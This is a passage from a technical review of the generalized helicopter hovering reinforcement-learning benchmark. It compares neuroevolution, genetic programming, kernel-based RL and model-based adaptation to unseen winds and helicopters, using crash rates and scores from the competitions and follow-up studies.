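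Whiteson and colleagues expected this might happen and suggested enlarging Θ once agents approach the best possible score. GHH-09 did this by adding changing winds, and the 2008 winners later proposed FGHH, which varies the helicopter's dynamics. It is difficult to choose how wide to make the distribution, because even the best agents crash constantly if it is too wide.

The 2009 competition also exposed a weakness in the training set. The same team chose its fallback controller partly because it had not crashed in the ten training winds, but the controller failed to save the helicopter in the competition. The team afterwards called the training winds misleadingly easy. Training winds can be too easy by chance, even when the organizers draw training and test winds from the same distribution. Suppose that 5% of winds are dangerous for some controller. Ten training winds will include none of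 them 60% of the time, and 20 test winds will include at least one 64% of the time. The controller therefore has a 38% chance of looking safe in training and then meeting a dangerous wind in the competition. The hidden test in 2009 revealed a design choice that suited the training winds but not the full distribution.

The organizers kept their secret only during the competition. They later released the software and 100 test MDPs, so anyone who tunes an agent on GHH-08 today is using the open procedure. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the most common RL benchmarks still encouraged training and testing on the same environments. *Building2Building* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark, warns that researchers can also overfit a benchmark collectively by testing one algorithm after another on it.

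### Outside the hidden distribution

A good result on hidden environments is evidence that the agent will do well in other environments from the same distribution. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns such results into a formal guarantee that, with a chosen level of confidence, the policy will reach a given score on the next unseen task with at least a stated probability. The guarantee holds only if the next task comes from the same distribution as the tests. Even then, 15 tests are weak evidence, because an agent that gets through 15 independently drawn winds without a crash could still crash in up to 18% of winds, at 95% confidence.

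For a different distribution one needs some assumption about how different it is. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) uses a standard bound for this. Let G be the test distribution, T the distribution at the place where the aircraft will fly, and let the loss be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Then

crash rate under T ≤ crash rate under G + √(½ KL(T‖G))

KL(T‖G), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose an agent crashes in 1% of GHH-08's winds, and the real site has only the winds from the northern half. Each of these is twice as likely there as in the test, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, and the bound on the crash rate at the site is 60%. Simple counting gives a much tighter limit of 2%, which is the rate if all the crashes happened in northerly winds. But if the site occasionally has a north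 wind of 6 m/s, which GHH-08 never produces, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no information. Counting doesn't help either, because the agent has never flown in such a wind.

Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether an agent copes outside its test range, and the results vary widely. In *Flying on Imagination* (2026), a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, learned to fly around obstacles. One policy succeeded in 99.5% of flights in the layout it had trained on, but its crash rate rose from 0.5% to 44.5% in an unfamiliar one. A policy trained with more varied obstacles succeeded in 72% of flights there. The result was much better in *Learning step-level dynamic soaring in shear flow* (2026), which used a simulated glider that draws energy from differences in wind speed. Its policy had trained only in uniform wind fields, yet succeeded more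 than 95% of the time in winds that varied from place to place.

A learned controller can do worse in conditions milder than those it trained in, and a test that only makes conditions harsher would miss this. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026) describes a policy trained to land on a vessel in moderately rough water (sea state 4). It succeeded in 91% of landings during training, but its median success rate fell to 82% with no waves and simpler wind.

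Researchers can at least report results from conditions similar to those in training separately from results in conditions beyond them. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which cites the 2011 argument, calls the first interpolation and the second extrapolation. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) follows this pattern. The researchers trained its horizontal-wind policy in mean winds of 3 to 12 m/s, tested it in 225 new flights, and then tested it unchanged in winds of 13 to 15 m/s.

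All of these tests depend on having many environments to draw from. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that someone who wants to control one physical machine usually has no set of other machines to try the algorithm on first. It suggests tuning the algorithm on a set of simulators that resemble the machine, but reports no known case of anyone doing this and adds that the procedure might introduce biases of its own.

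## How do evolved neural networks learn to hover, and how do other learners compare?

The team that won the 2008 helicopter event trained its agent mostly on the ten training winds, before the scored flights. Koppejan and Whiteson's *Neuroevolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Generalized Control of Simulated Helicopters* describes the method, neuroevolution, which changes neural networks at random, tests each one in flight and keeps those that score best. Each run produces a policy for one wind.

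### How a network evolves

The simplest network they used has a single layer. It has nine inputs (position, velocity and orientation) and four outputs, one for each control, and a connection from every input to every output. Each of these 36 connections has a weight. The baseline policy can be written as a network of this kind. For the cyclic control that tilts the rotor forwards or backwards, its formula is

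−0.0185 × x − 0.0322 × u + 0.7904 × θ

where x is the forward distance from the target, u is the forward speed and θ is the orientation entry for pitch. The other six inputs have a weight of zero. Evolution treats the network as a list of such numbers and changes nothing else.

Effraimidis (2016), in *Computation Approaches for Continuous Reinforcement Learning Problems*, repeated the winners' method and gives its settings. It works as follows:

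1. Make 50 networks by copying a starting network and changing some of the weights in each copy at random.
2. Fly each network for one ten-minute episode. The total reward is its score.
3. Pick parents by a weighted lottery in which a better score gives a better chance.
4. Make one new network. Either combine two parents, taking each weight from one of them or averaging the two, and then perhaps change a few weights at random, or copy a single parent and change some of its weights.
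5. Put the new network in the place of the worst one, fly it to get its score, and return to step 3.

To mutate, or randomly change, a weight, the program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8, then either adds it to the old weight or replaces the old weight with it. Such changes are large compared with the baseline policy's weights. For example, the baseline raises the collective by about 0.05 for each metre the helicopter has sunk. If a mutation adds 0.8 to that weight, a helicopter one metre too low gets full collective. Many new networks must therefore fly terribly, but a crash in the designers' own simulator wastes only computing time.

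Koppejan and Whiteson scored each network on a single flight and, unlike PEGASUS, did not replay the same random disturbances. Averaging several flights did not improve the results. A single flight was probably enough partly because it lasted ten minutes and contained 60,000 small disturbances, whose effects largely cancel. The scenarios that Ng's group used lasted only 35 seconds.

Evolving a strong policy still took tens of thousands of flights. Effraimidis allowed 120,000 per run, which would take a real helicopter more than two years of continuous flying. The competition allowed only 1,000 flights in each wind.

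### Four starting points

Koppejan and Whiteson compared the single-layer network with the multi-layer network that Ng's group had wired by hand for their own helicopter. They started each network both from scratch and from weights that reproduce the baseline policy (seeding). They ran each of the four variants ten times in each of the ten training winds, for 400 runs in all.

| Network | Starting point | Outcome over 100 runs |
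|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | From scratch | Slow start, then almost the same final score as with seeding |
| Single-layer | Baseline policy | Fast start, but clearly worse in the end than the seeded multi-layer network |
| Multi-layer | From scratch | Worst average, although most runs ended well |
| Multi-layer | Baseline policy | Fast start and the best average |

Seeding saves the time it takes to learn to stay in the air. A network whose weights are all zero holds every control at zero. The helicopter sinks, since it needs a collective of about 0.23 to carry its weight, and nothing corrects a tilt. Most of the first mutated copies presumably crash within seconds. Evolution can still make progress, because the crash penalty grows with the time remaining, so a network that survives one second longer loses about 17,500 fewer points. But the population has to go from very short flights to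 complete ones before it can get better at hovering.

A seeded population already contains a network that can fly for ten minutes. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, the baseline policy lost about 78,000 points per flight. That is hundreds of times more than the best agents lose, but an immediate crash loses over 130 times as many points as the baseline.

The baseline policy is linear, so it only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, while the multi-layer network also contains curved functions. Koppejan and Whiteson made the two equivalent at the start by setting each link from the hidden nodes to the outputs to either 1, which passes a signal on unchanged, or 0, which blocks it. Evolution could then introduce the curved functions wherever they improved the score.

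The multi-layer network probably ended up performing better because its curved parts limit the response to large errors. A linear controller responds 100 times as strongly to a ten-metre error as to a ten-centimetre one. If its weights are large enough to correct small errors firmly, a large error makes it tilt the helicopter violently.

The poor average of the unseeded multi-layer networks is misleading because a few runs got stuck early at very bad scores. Koppejan and Whiteson found that the vast majority of runs came close to the seeded version, only more slowly. If 95 runs end with a loss of 300 points per flight and five with a loss of 100,000, for example, the average loss is 5,285, far from the result of any run, while the median is 300. A designer who can repeat the evolution and keep the best result loses little from an occasional failure of this kind.

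The network's structure may partly explain why some runs got stuck. In the hand-wired design, a signal passes through several weights in a row. If a later weight is zero, changing an earlier one has no effect on the control, so evolution has to find useful values for both before the score improves. In a single-layer network, changing any weight affects a control directly.

### Why evolving the wiring did not help

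The hand-wired network was much better than the single-layer one, so an even better wiring might exist. Koppejan and Whiteson tried two methods that evolve the connections as well as the weights, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) and AEONN (Alternating Extension and Optimization of Neural Networks). NEAT uses two extra kinds of mutation, one that adds a connection and one that adds a node. It numbers each addition so that it can match parts with a common origin when it combines two differently wired parents.

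Neither method found a network that beat the hand-wired one. Koppejan and Whiteson suspect this is because experts had engineered that design carefully and because there are too many possible wirings to search. Even without hidden nodes, each of the 36 possible connections can be present or absent, which gives about 69 billion wirings. The program must also find good weights for a wiring to judge it fairly, and a promising new connection can easily look useless while its weight is still wrong.

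The hand-wired network therefore contains knowledge that evolution did not find, such as which errors each control should respond to. Neuroevolution's success on this task is good evidence that it can tune such a design, but not that it can come up with one. The article's table of controls could mislead anyone rebuilding the controller, because it swaps the two cyclic controls. The article's web page has a correction, and the accompanying source code has them the right way round.

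### The same network in another wind

Each of these networks evolved in a single wind. To test them in other winds, Koppejan and Whiteson took the best seeded single-layer network and the best seeded multi-layer network from each training wind and flew each one ten times in each of the ten winds. This gave 1,000 flights for each type of network.

The single-layer networks often crashed in winds they had not evolved in. The multi-layer networks never crashed, but their average loss across the ten winds was about ten times as large as in the winds they had evolved in. In Effraimidis's repetition, one multi-layer network lost about 270 points per flight in one unfamiliar wind and about 3,800 in another.

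The baseline formula above shows why a network can do so much worse in another wind. To hold still in a steady wind, the helicopter has to lean into it. Once it has stopped moving, the cyclic command must be close to zero, or the helicopter would keep tilting, so 0.0185 × x must equal 0.7904 × θ. For a lean of 3 degrees, θ is about 0.026 and x is 1.1 metres. The baseline policy comes to rest that far from the target because only a position error can make it hold the lean.

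Evolution can remove this error by adding a constant to the formula, which makes the helicopter lean by the right amount when it is on target. But the constant is right for only one wind. In an equally strong wind from the opposite direction, it pushes the helicopter the wrong way, and the error grows to 2.2 metres. That error alone lowers the score by about 5 points per step, or 30,000 per flight. The evolved networks presumably react more strongly to position than the baseline does, so their errors would be smaller, but a fixed network has the same problem because it doesn't measure the wind and has no memory of earlier flights.

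### Evolving during the flights that count

The winners' large random changes would be disastrous in scored flights, but in 2008 a team from Madrid entered an agent that evolved entirely during those flights. Martín H. and de Lope (2009) describe the method, which they built specifically for the competition, in *Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*.

According to Koppejan and Whiteson, the Madrid agent limited the danger by using single-layer networks and starting from the baseline policy, which stays in the air. Mutation and the mixing of parents could change the weights only very slightly, so a new network flew much like its parents. If the parents were well away from crashing, the new network probably was too. Progress is slow with this method because it takes many small steps to get far from the baseline.

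The Madrid agent matched the eventual winner for about the first third of the testing but finished fourth, with three crashes in 15,000 flights. If all three happened early in a flight, the agent lost about 31 million points to them, an average of 2,100 per flight across the competition. Small changes make each new network less risky, but the agent tries a great many networks and can check each one only by flying it.

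In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, an evolutionary learner failed more often than the paper's method on two simpler tasks, parking a car and balancing a pole, although its final performance at parking was similar. An updated version of the Madrid agent won the 2009 competition without a crash. Koppejan and Whiteson later tried to test that agent further. The Madrid team shared its source code but could not supply the weights the agent depended on, which came from an improvised training programme before the competition, or enough detail to recreate them. The agent's 20 competition runs are therefore the main evidence of how safe it was.

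### Evolving formulas instead of networks

Genetic programming evolves mathematical formulas instead of neural networks and stores each formula as a tree. The tree for 0.0513 × z + 0.23 has a plus sign at the top, with 0.23 on one branch and 0.0513 × z on the other. Two parent formulas produce offspring by exchanging branches, so the structure of the formulas evolves along with the numbers.

Dracopoulos and Effraimidis (2012), in *Genetic programming for generalised helicopter hovering control*, applied this to the competition task and concluded that the formulas performed about as well as the 2008 winner, and in some cases better. Effraimidis's thesis reaches a similar conclusion and describes the experiment in detail. Each of the 500 candidates had four formulas, one per control. The formulas could use nine numbers from the state, the constants in the baseline policy, and functions such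 as addition, multiplication, square roots, exponentials and sines. The first candidates included the baseline policy, as in the winners' seeded runs, and the program copied it into every later generation.

A candidate that lost s points in its flight received the fitness

1 / (1 + s)

and its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to this number. A candidate that lost 500 points was therefore about 156 times as likely to reproduce as the baseline policy, with its loss of 78,000, and some 20,000 times as likely as one that crashed at once. The rule removes formulas that crash in the training wind very quickly. It can't detect formulas that would crash in other winds.

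Effraimidis ran genetic programming ten times in each of ten winds, for 120 generations per run. Each candidate flew once, so a run used 60,000 flights, half the number allowed for the neural networks. Effraimidis then flew the candidates in winds 0 to 4 to choose one controller of each kind from each training wind, and tested each chosen controller 100 times in each of winds 5 to 9. Both steps skipped the wind a controller had evolved in. The totals below are sums of the thesis's crash counts.

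| Controller | Crashes in 4,500 test flights | Controllers that never crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 343 (7.6%) | 0 of 10 |
| Single-layer network | 77 (1.7%) | 7 of 10 |
| Multi-layer network | 12 (0.3%) | 8 of 10 |

(In one case the thesis gives two different counts for the same formulas in the same wind, 0 and 100. The score printed beside both is identical, and there would be no score at all if every flight had crashed, so the table uses 0.)

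These totals make it hard to accept that genetic programming performed about as well as the winner. The thesis leaves every crashed flight out of its scores. In wind 8, one set of formulas crashed in 63 of 100 flights, while the corresponding multi-layer network never crashed. The formulas still have the better printed score, a loss of 92,901 against 161,663. Under the competition's rules, 63 crashes halfway through the flight would add about 330 million points to their loss. Even the safest set of formulas crashed once in 400 flights. If that crash happened halfway through the flight, it would add about 13,000 points to the average loss per flight, which was otherwise about 790.

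Among flights that did not crash, genetic programming scored better than the multi-layer network in 34 of the 45 combinations of training and test wind, but better than the single-layer network in only 13. The formulas it evolved can hover accurately, but they crash far too often for a task in which one crash outweighs thousands of good flights.

In Effraimidis's thesis, single-layer networks scored better than multi-layer ones in 38 of the 45 combinations when crashes were left out, and most of the single-layer networks never crashed. This does not fit easily with Koppejan and Whiteson's result, though the way each study chose its networks may explain part of the difference. Koppejan and Whiteson took the network that did best in its own wind, while Effraimidis took the one that did best in several other winds, which would weed out single-layer networks tuned too closely to one wind. The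 multi-layer networks still crashed least in both studies, but Effraimidis's result makes it less certain how much of their advantage comes from the wiring.

### Learning from every step

Evolution uses only the total reward from a ten-minute flight, while most other RL methods learn from each of the flight's 6,000 steps. Many of these methods estimate Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The agent's policy is then to take the action with the highest estimate in each state.

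SARSA is a standard method of this kind. After every step it compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next state and action, and moves the old estimate a little towards that sum. It then discards the step. Kernel-based RL keeps all the steps instead. To estimate the value of an action in state s, it looks up every recorded step i in which the agent took that action:

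Q(s, a) = the sum over these steps of κ(s, sᵢ) × [rᵢ + γ V(s′ᵢ)]

Here rᵢ is the reward the agent received, s′ᵢ is the state it reached, and V is the value of the best action there. The weight κ is larger for recorded states more like s, and the weights add up to 1. Ng's group used much the same idea to predict a helicopter's motion from similar moments in a recording.

Kernel-based RL needs the probability of moving from each recorded state to every other one. With 50,000 recorded steps, that means 2.5 billion probabilities, and doubling the data quadruples the number. Barreto and colleagues avoid this growth with kernel-based stochastic factorization. The method selects a small set of representative states and splits each move between recorded states into two stages, first to a representative state and then to the other recorded state.

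In an example with three recorded states and two representative ones, table D gives the probabilities of going from recorded to representative states, with rows (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Table K gives the probabilities of going from representative to recorded states, with rows (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.8). Multiplying D by K gives the full table of moves between the three recorded states. Multiplying K by D gives the moves between the two representative states, with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). This smaller table keeps basic properties of the full one, and the program can find a policy from it much faster. The smaller table stays the same size when new data change its numbers.

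For the helicopter, Barreto and colleagues used 500 representative states, which they found by clustering the first 50,000 steps. Both their method and SARSA need a limited list of actions, so each control had only four settings, which makes 256 combinations. The researchers chose these settings, and most of SARSA's other parameters, to give SARSA the best results they could, so any bias in the set-up should favour SARSA.

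Both agents began by acting entirely at random and reduced the share of random actions by 30% every 50,000 steps. Over 50 runs, their performance levelled off after about 70,000 episodes. By then the kernel-based agent stayed in the air about 2.25 times as long as SARSA before crashing. Its calculations took longer at first, but once its model had settled, each step took only slightly longer than SARSA's.

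This is a clear win over SARSA, but neither agent would have been useful in the competition. Hayat's random agent had flights of only two to seven steps. If these agents' random flights were as short, each agent crashed at least 7,000 times before the first reduction in random actions. Barreto and colleagues gave the agents no baseline policy or other knowledge of helicopters because they wanted to compare the algorithms, not to achieve the best possible hovering.

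For the same reason, their result can't be ranked against the evolved networks. They measured how long the agents flew before crashing, while Koppejan and Whiteson measured the reward of networks that mostly started from a policy that never crashed. The evolved networks could also set each control to any value in its range. Kernel-based RL needs a discount factor γ below 1, while the competition counted all rewards equally.

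### Evolution and deep RL

Researchers now train many neural-network controllers with deep RL, which usually relies on gradients. A gradient indicates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the expected reward, so the program can adjust thousands of weights in a useful direction at once. The winners' method had to test random changes to find out whether they helped.

The available scores don't show whether deep RL or evolution is better at hovering. Hayat's deep RL network lost about 4,200 points per flight, while good evolved networks lost a few hundred in a familiar wind. But Hayat used the 2014 software, which had noisy observations and task settings that entrants did not know, so differences in the task may explain the gap as much as the method does.

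Evolution has also become more like gradient-based learning. *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2020) compared several evolutionary methods on a wide range of control problems. One of them, OpenAI-ES, equalled or beat the others on every problem. It makes many randomly altered copies of a network, scores them, and moves the original network's weights towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. With enough copies, this approximates the gradient without backpropagation. Pagliuca and colleagues also found that the evolutionary methods work well with large numbers of weights and do not depend heavily on their settings.

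They found that reward functions tuned for RL methods did not necessarily work well for evolution, and vice versa. A benchmark with a single fixed reward can therefore favour one family of methods, and the hovering reward may well favour evolution. The winners' method soon replaces a network that crashes, so it makes little difference whether the penalty is one million points or ten million. But a gradient-based learner that estimates future reward has to represent both the crash penalty and the differences of a few points between good and excellent hovering. Designers can shrink the penalty for training, but then they are no longer training on the competition's reward.

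Some researchers combine evolution with gradient-based learning. Gavra (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, developed a hybrid for aircraft that have to keep flying after a fault. In this type of hybrid, a population of networks evolves while a gradient-based learner trains on data from their flights, and the learner's network can then join the population. The evolving networks give the learner varied experience, and it learns from every step. On a detailed simulation of a fixed-wing aircraft, the hybrid followed the commanded attitude more accurately than a leading deep RL method in nine out of ten cases. It also moved the controls more smoothly, which the hovering benchmark does not reward.

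## How can an agent adapt to a wind or a helicopter it has never met?

An agent in the competition can't evolve a new policy for each wind during the scored flights, because evolution takes tens of thousands of flights and a run allows only 1,000. The agent has to do most of its learning outside the scored flights and use a few of them to find out what works in the current wind.

Koppejan and Whiteson developed two kinds of solution. Their model-free method prepares several policies in advance and picks the one that flies best. Their model-based method uses flight data to learn a model of the helicopter in the new wind, then evolves a policy inside that model.

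### Ten policies prepared in advance

The model-free method won the 2008 event. Before the competition, Koppejan and Whiteson evolved a specialized policy for each of the ten training winds. In every test run, the agent flew each of these policies for one episode, then used the best-scoring one for the remaining 990 episodes.

The ten trial flights lose few points compared with what they save. Suppose the ten policies lose an average of 3,000 points per flight in a new wind, and the best of them loses 400. The trials would lose 30,000 points and the other 990 flights, flown with the best policy, would lose 396,000, for a total of 426,000. An agent that picked one of the ten at random and kept it would lose 3 million on average.

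The method works only if every trial flight is safe, because an immediate crash would carry the same penalty as 25 complete runs at 426,000 points each. The risk was reasonable in a steady wind, since the specialized multi-layer networks had not crashed in any of the training winds. One ten-minute flight is also long enough to judge a policy. With ten practice winds drawn at random from the 2008 range, a new wind is typically a little under 2 m/s from the nearest one, so the agent usually has a policy that makes the helicopter lean by roughly the right amount. But the agent can never do better than the best of its ten policies.

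Six entries completed the 2008 test runs. Only the winner and one other entry, which hovered much less accurately, finished without a crash. According to Koppejan and Whiteson, every rival lost at least 100 times as many points as the winner. Crashes may not explain the whole gap. If the winner lost 400 points per flight, it lost 6 million over the 15,000 flights, and 100 times that equals the points lost in 57 immediate crashes. The Madrid agent crashed only three times, so it must also have hovered badly in some of the later winds, unless the stated margin is too large.

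### What the model contains

At the time of the competition, Koppejan and Whiteson could not learn models accurate enough for evolving policies. They later succeeded with the six Stanford equations for a hovering helicopter, which the table lists without their noise terms.

| Changing quantity | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Forward speed u | C₁ × u + g₁ + D₁ |
| Sideways speed v | C₂ × v + g₂ + D₂ |
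| Downward speed w | C₃ × w + g₃ + K₃ × main rotor collective + D₃ |
| Roll rate p | C₄ × p + K₄ × left-right cyclic + D₄ |
| Pitch rate q | C₅ × q + K₅ × forward-backward cyclic + D₅ |
| Yaw rate r | C₆ × r + K₆ × tail rotor collective + D₆ |

The C terms are damping, which slows any motion in proportion to its speed, so C is negative. The g terms are for gravity and change as the helicopter tilts. The D terms are constant pushes, such as the sideways thrust of the tail rotor in the second equation.

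The K terms give the strength of each control. *Typo HelicopterHover.py*, Clement's bug report on another version of the simulator, lists them as 33.04, −33.32, 70.54 and −42.15. The last is for the main rotor collective. Multiplying it by 0.23, the baseline policy's collective at rest, gives an upward acceleration of 9.7 m/s², which almost cancels gravity.

*Learning vehicular dynamics, with application to modeling helicopters*, by Abbeel, Ganapathi and Ng, explains why the equations should predict accelerations. Suppose a helicopter flying forwards at 5 m/s quickly turns its nose 90 degrees. It keeps moving in its old direction, so its forward speed drops to zero and its sideways speed becomes 5 m/s, although nothing has pushed it. A model that directly predicts changes in forward and sideways speed has to learn this effect from data, and the common linear models could not represent it.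 If the model predicts only the acceleration, the program can calculate the effect of the turn with geometry. This helped most on flight data that included manoeuvres such as circles, and less near hover, where the helicopter moves slowly.

None of the equations mentions wind, but the D terms can account for a steady one. Air resistance depends on the helicopter's speed relative to the air. If the air moves forwards at speed W, the damping term becomes

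C₁ × (u − W) = C₁ × u − C₁ × W

The part −C₁ × W stays the same whatever the helicopter does, so the fitting procedure includes it in D₁. For example, if C₁ is −0.2 and there is a tailwind of 5 m/s, D₁ rises by 1 m/s². A policy evolved in this model will learn to tilt the helicopter back by about 6 degrees, the angle at which gravity cancels the push.

This works only while the helicopter keeps its heading, which a hovering agent tries to do anyway. The equations describe motion along the helicopter's own axes, so after a quarter turn the same wind would blow from the side and belong in D₂. In the 2009 task, however, the wind changes, so no constant can represent it.

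### Learning the coefficients from one flight

To collect data, the agent flies one episode with a generic policy that Koppejan and Whiteson evolved without wind. This policy hovers imprecisely in the wind but does not crash in any of the 2008 conditions. The flight produces 6,000 states, and each consecutive pair shows how the helicopter responded to a command. The agent subtracts gravity, which it calculates from the orientation, and looks for the coefficients that best fit the remaining acceleration.

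Three made-up measurements are enough to show how this works for vertical motion:

| Downward speed (m/s) | Collective | Acceleration without gravity (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −8.3 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −8.8 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −10.4 |

At zero speed, raising the collective by 0.05 changes the acceleration by −2.1, so K₃ is −2.1 / 0.05 = −42. With the collective at 0.20, sinking at 1 m/s changes the acceleration by −0.5, so C₃ is −0.5. At rest with the same collective, the collective contributes −42 × 0.20 = −8.4 m/s², but the measured acceleration is −8.3, so D₃ is 0.1.

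Actual flight data are noisy, so no set of coefficients fits every pair exactly. Linear regression finds the set with the smallest sum of squared errors. The program then sets the amount of random noise in the model based on the size of the remaining errors. Even a good fit is an approximation, because the simulator updates the helicopter ten times between observations.

Koppejan and Whiteson compared linear regression, which minimizes the error in predicting the next state, with two ways of evolving the coefficients. One minimized the same error, and the other minimized the error in predicting the generic policy's total reward for a whole flight. Predicting total reward seems closer to the model's purpose, which is to score new policies. For each of 100 test winds, they fitted a model in each of the three ways, evolved policies in every model, and flew the best policy five times in the actual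 wind.

The models fitted to total reward were much less useful than those fitted to the next state, probably because the reward squares every error and so loses its direction. A helicopter that hovers a metre north of the target loses as many points as one that hovers a metre south. A model with the wind blowing the wrong way could therefore predict the generic policy's score almost perfectly, yet a policy evolved in it would tilt the helicopter the wrong way in the actual wind. Next-state predictions would reveal the mistake, because the model would predict acceleration in the wrong direction.

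Linear regression also produced better models than evolution did when both minimized the error in the next state. The coefficients in these equations only multiply known quantities or add to them, so the sum of squared errors normally has a single lowest point, which a formula can find exactly in one pass through the data. Evolution approaches that point through random changes and needed about 2,000 evaluations on average.

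Fitting a model to predict one step ahead isn't always best, though. Abbeel and colleagues fitted models to recordings from two real helicopters, an XCell Tempest and a larger Bergen Industrial Twin, and tested how well each model predicted the next two seconds of flight. They compared one-step regression with a method that minimizes the errors over the whole two seconds. The second method is harder to compute because each predicted state depends on the earlier predictions, and therefore on the coefficients being fitted. Their program simulates two seconds with its current coefficients, treats the predicted states as fixed, solves a regression for better coefficients, and repeats. The two-second method was consistently more accurate, but on the Tempest data it took an hour and 20 minutes, while one-step regression took less than a second.

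The two findings are compatible. The competition's simulator uses equations of the same form as the model, so coefficients close to the true ones will predict well over any length of time. A real helicopter does not follow these equations exactly, so the best coefficients depend on how far ahead one wants to predict. The two-second method also compares complete states, which preserves information about direction that a total reward loses.

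The task is also easier than learning to fly an unfamiliar aircraft because the model closely matches the simulator. Experts had already supplied the right form of equation, and the agent only had to estimate its parameters. Koppejan and Whiteson conclude that model-based methods are feasible for helicopter hovering only when such expertise is available.

### Why one flight was not enough

In the basic model-based method, the agent flies the generic policy once, learns a model, evolves a new policy in that model and uses it for the other 999 flights. Koppejan and Whiteson tested this method on 100 new winds. To their surprise, the method lost more points on average than the model-free method that had won the competition.

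They attribute this to noise in the flight data, which sometimes made a model learned from one flight inaccurate. The generic policy may have added to the problem by hovering too steadily. If the collective hardly moves, the data contain little information about its effect, and a small amount of noise can change K₃ a lot. Evolution can then make the problem worse, because it tries thousands of policies in the model and keeps the one with the best score, which may be one that benefits from the model's errors.

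The basic method cannot recover from a bad model. If the resulting policy loses 5,000 points per flight, the agent repeats that loss 999 times. The model-free agent at least chooses a policy that has already flown well in the actual wind.

An incremental version of the model-based method lets the agent adapt to a new wind or helicopter between flights. After each flight, the agent fits a new model to all the data so far and evolves a new policy for the next flight. It stops learning once a policy scores at least as well in the actual wind as the model predicted. For example, suppose the model predicts a loss of 250 points. If the policy loses 900, the model is wrong somewhere, and the agent keeps learning. If the policy loses 240, the agent uses it for the rest of the run.

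Each new policy also flies differently from the last, so the data begin to include commands the generic policy never gave. The method reliably found an accurate model within a few flights. Over 1,000 flights, it lost significantly fewer points than the basic version or the model-free method because it could tailor a policy to any steady wind instead of using the closest of ten policies.

The competition's scoring favours this approach because it counts flights and ignores computing time. The agent may run tens of thousands of simulated flights between two scored ones. A real helicopter would have to land and wait for this training to finish, or keep flying its old policy until then. *Online Adaptive Helicopter Control Using Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming* (Helder, van Kampen and Pavel, 2021) describes a way to avoid such long training. Its controller learns while it flies, using a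 local model that describes only how the aircraft responds around its present state. A local model can be much simpler than one that has to remain accurate for a whole simulated flight.

### A different helicopter in every run

Koppejan and Whiteson designed fully generalized helicopter hovering (FGHH) so that no single policy would be safe for every helicopter. Each run has a different helicopter, made by varying twelve of the coefficients that determine how it moves, and there is no wind. For a coefficient with the usual value d, the software draws a new value from a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation σ × |d|, so a larger σ makes the helicopters differ more.

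At σ = 0.3, about 70% of helicopters have at least one of the twelve coefficients more than 50% away from its usual value. Using Clement's figure of −42.15 for the collective coefficient, one standard deviation is about 12.6. A helicopter whose collective is weaker by that amount needs a command of 0.33 to support its weight, and at the usual 0.23 it would accelerate downwards at 3 m/s². The baseline policy raises the collective only when the helicopter is too low or sinking, so the helicopter would come to rest about two metres below the target.

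Occasionally a control works backwards. At σ = 0.3, a coefficient changes sign about once in 2,300 draws, so roughly one helicopter in 580 has at least one of its four controls reversed. Clement reported such a reversed sign as a software error. A developer replied that it should make no difference to the task, because an agent can always give the opposite command. That is true for an agent that learns from scratch. But on a helicopter with a reversed control, a policy evolved for the usual sign would respond to a tilt by increasing it, so no fixed policy can be safe on both kinds of helicopter.

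The model-free method is useless here, because trying ten specialized policies on an unknown helicopter is too dangerous. The incremental model-based method can still work, but its first flight is now risky, so the designers have to find a generic policy that can fly as many helicopters as possible without crashing. Koppejan and Whiteson assumed that they knew the distribution of helicopters, so they could generate as many practice helicopters as they wanted, but the agent still wasn't told which one it would fly in a given run.

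Some designers reduce the differences between aircraft that the policy has to handle. *General Purpose Low-Level Reinforcement Learning Control for Multi-Axis Rotor Aerial Vehicles* reports tests of one policy on a four-rotor and a six-rotor aircraft with different physical properties, both in simulation and in the real world. The policy outputs target accelerations, and presumably another part of the controller, which has information about the particular aircraft, turns these into motor speeds. An FGHH agent has no such information when it takes off.

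### How many test flights does each policy need?

In FGHH, evolution tests each candidate policy on randomly drawn helicopters, so luck strongly affects the scores. Suppose policy A crashes on 10% of helicopters and policy B on 30%. After one flight each, A has a 90% chance of not having crashed and B has a 70% chance, so evolution will often keep B. After five flights on different helicopters, the chances fall to 59% and 17%, and the difference is much easier to detect. Averaging a policy's score over several flights is called resampling.

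The number of flights needed depends on σ. Below 0.2, one flight per policy was enough. At 0.2, one flight still gave good results, but more flights eventually produced better policies. At 0.3, evolution made little progress with one flight per policy and stopped improving early with two. It needed at least five, so each generation of 50 policies required at least 250 simulated flights.

Many of those flights are wasted. If a policy crashes immediately on its first two helicopters, three more flights are unlikely to change its assessment. Two good policies may need ten flights each to show which is better. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, developed a method called a selection race, which gives more flights to policies that are harder to judge. Koppejan and Whiteson adapted it to choose 20 parents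 from each generation of 50.

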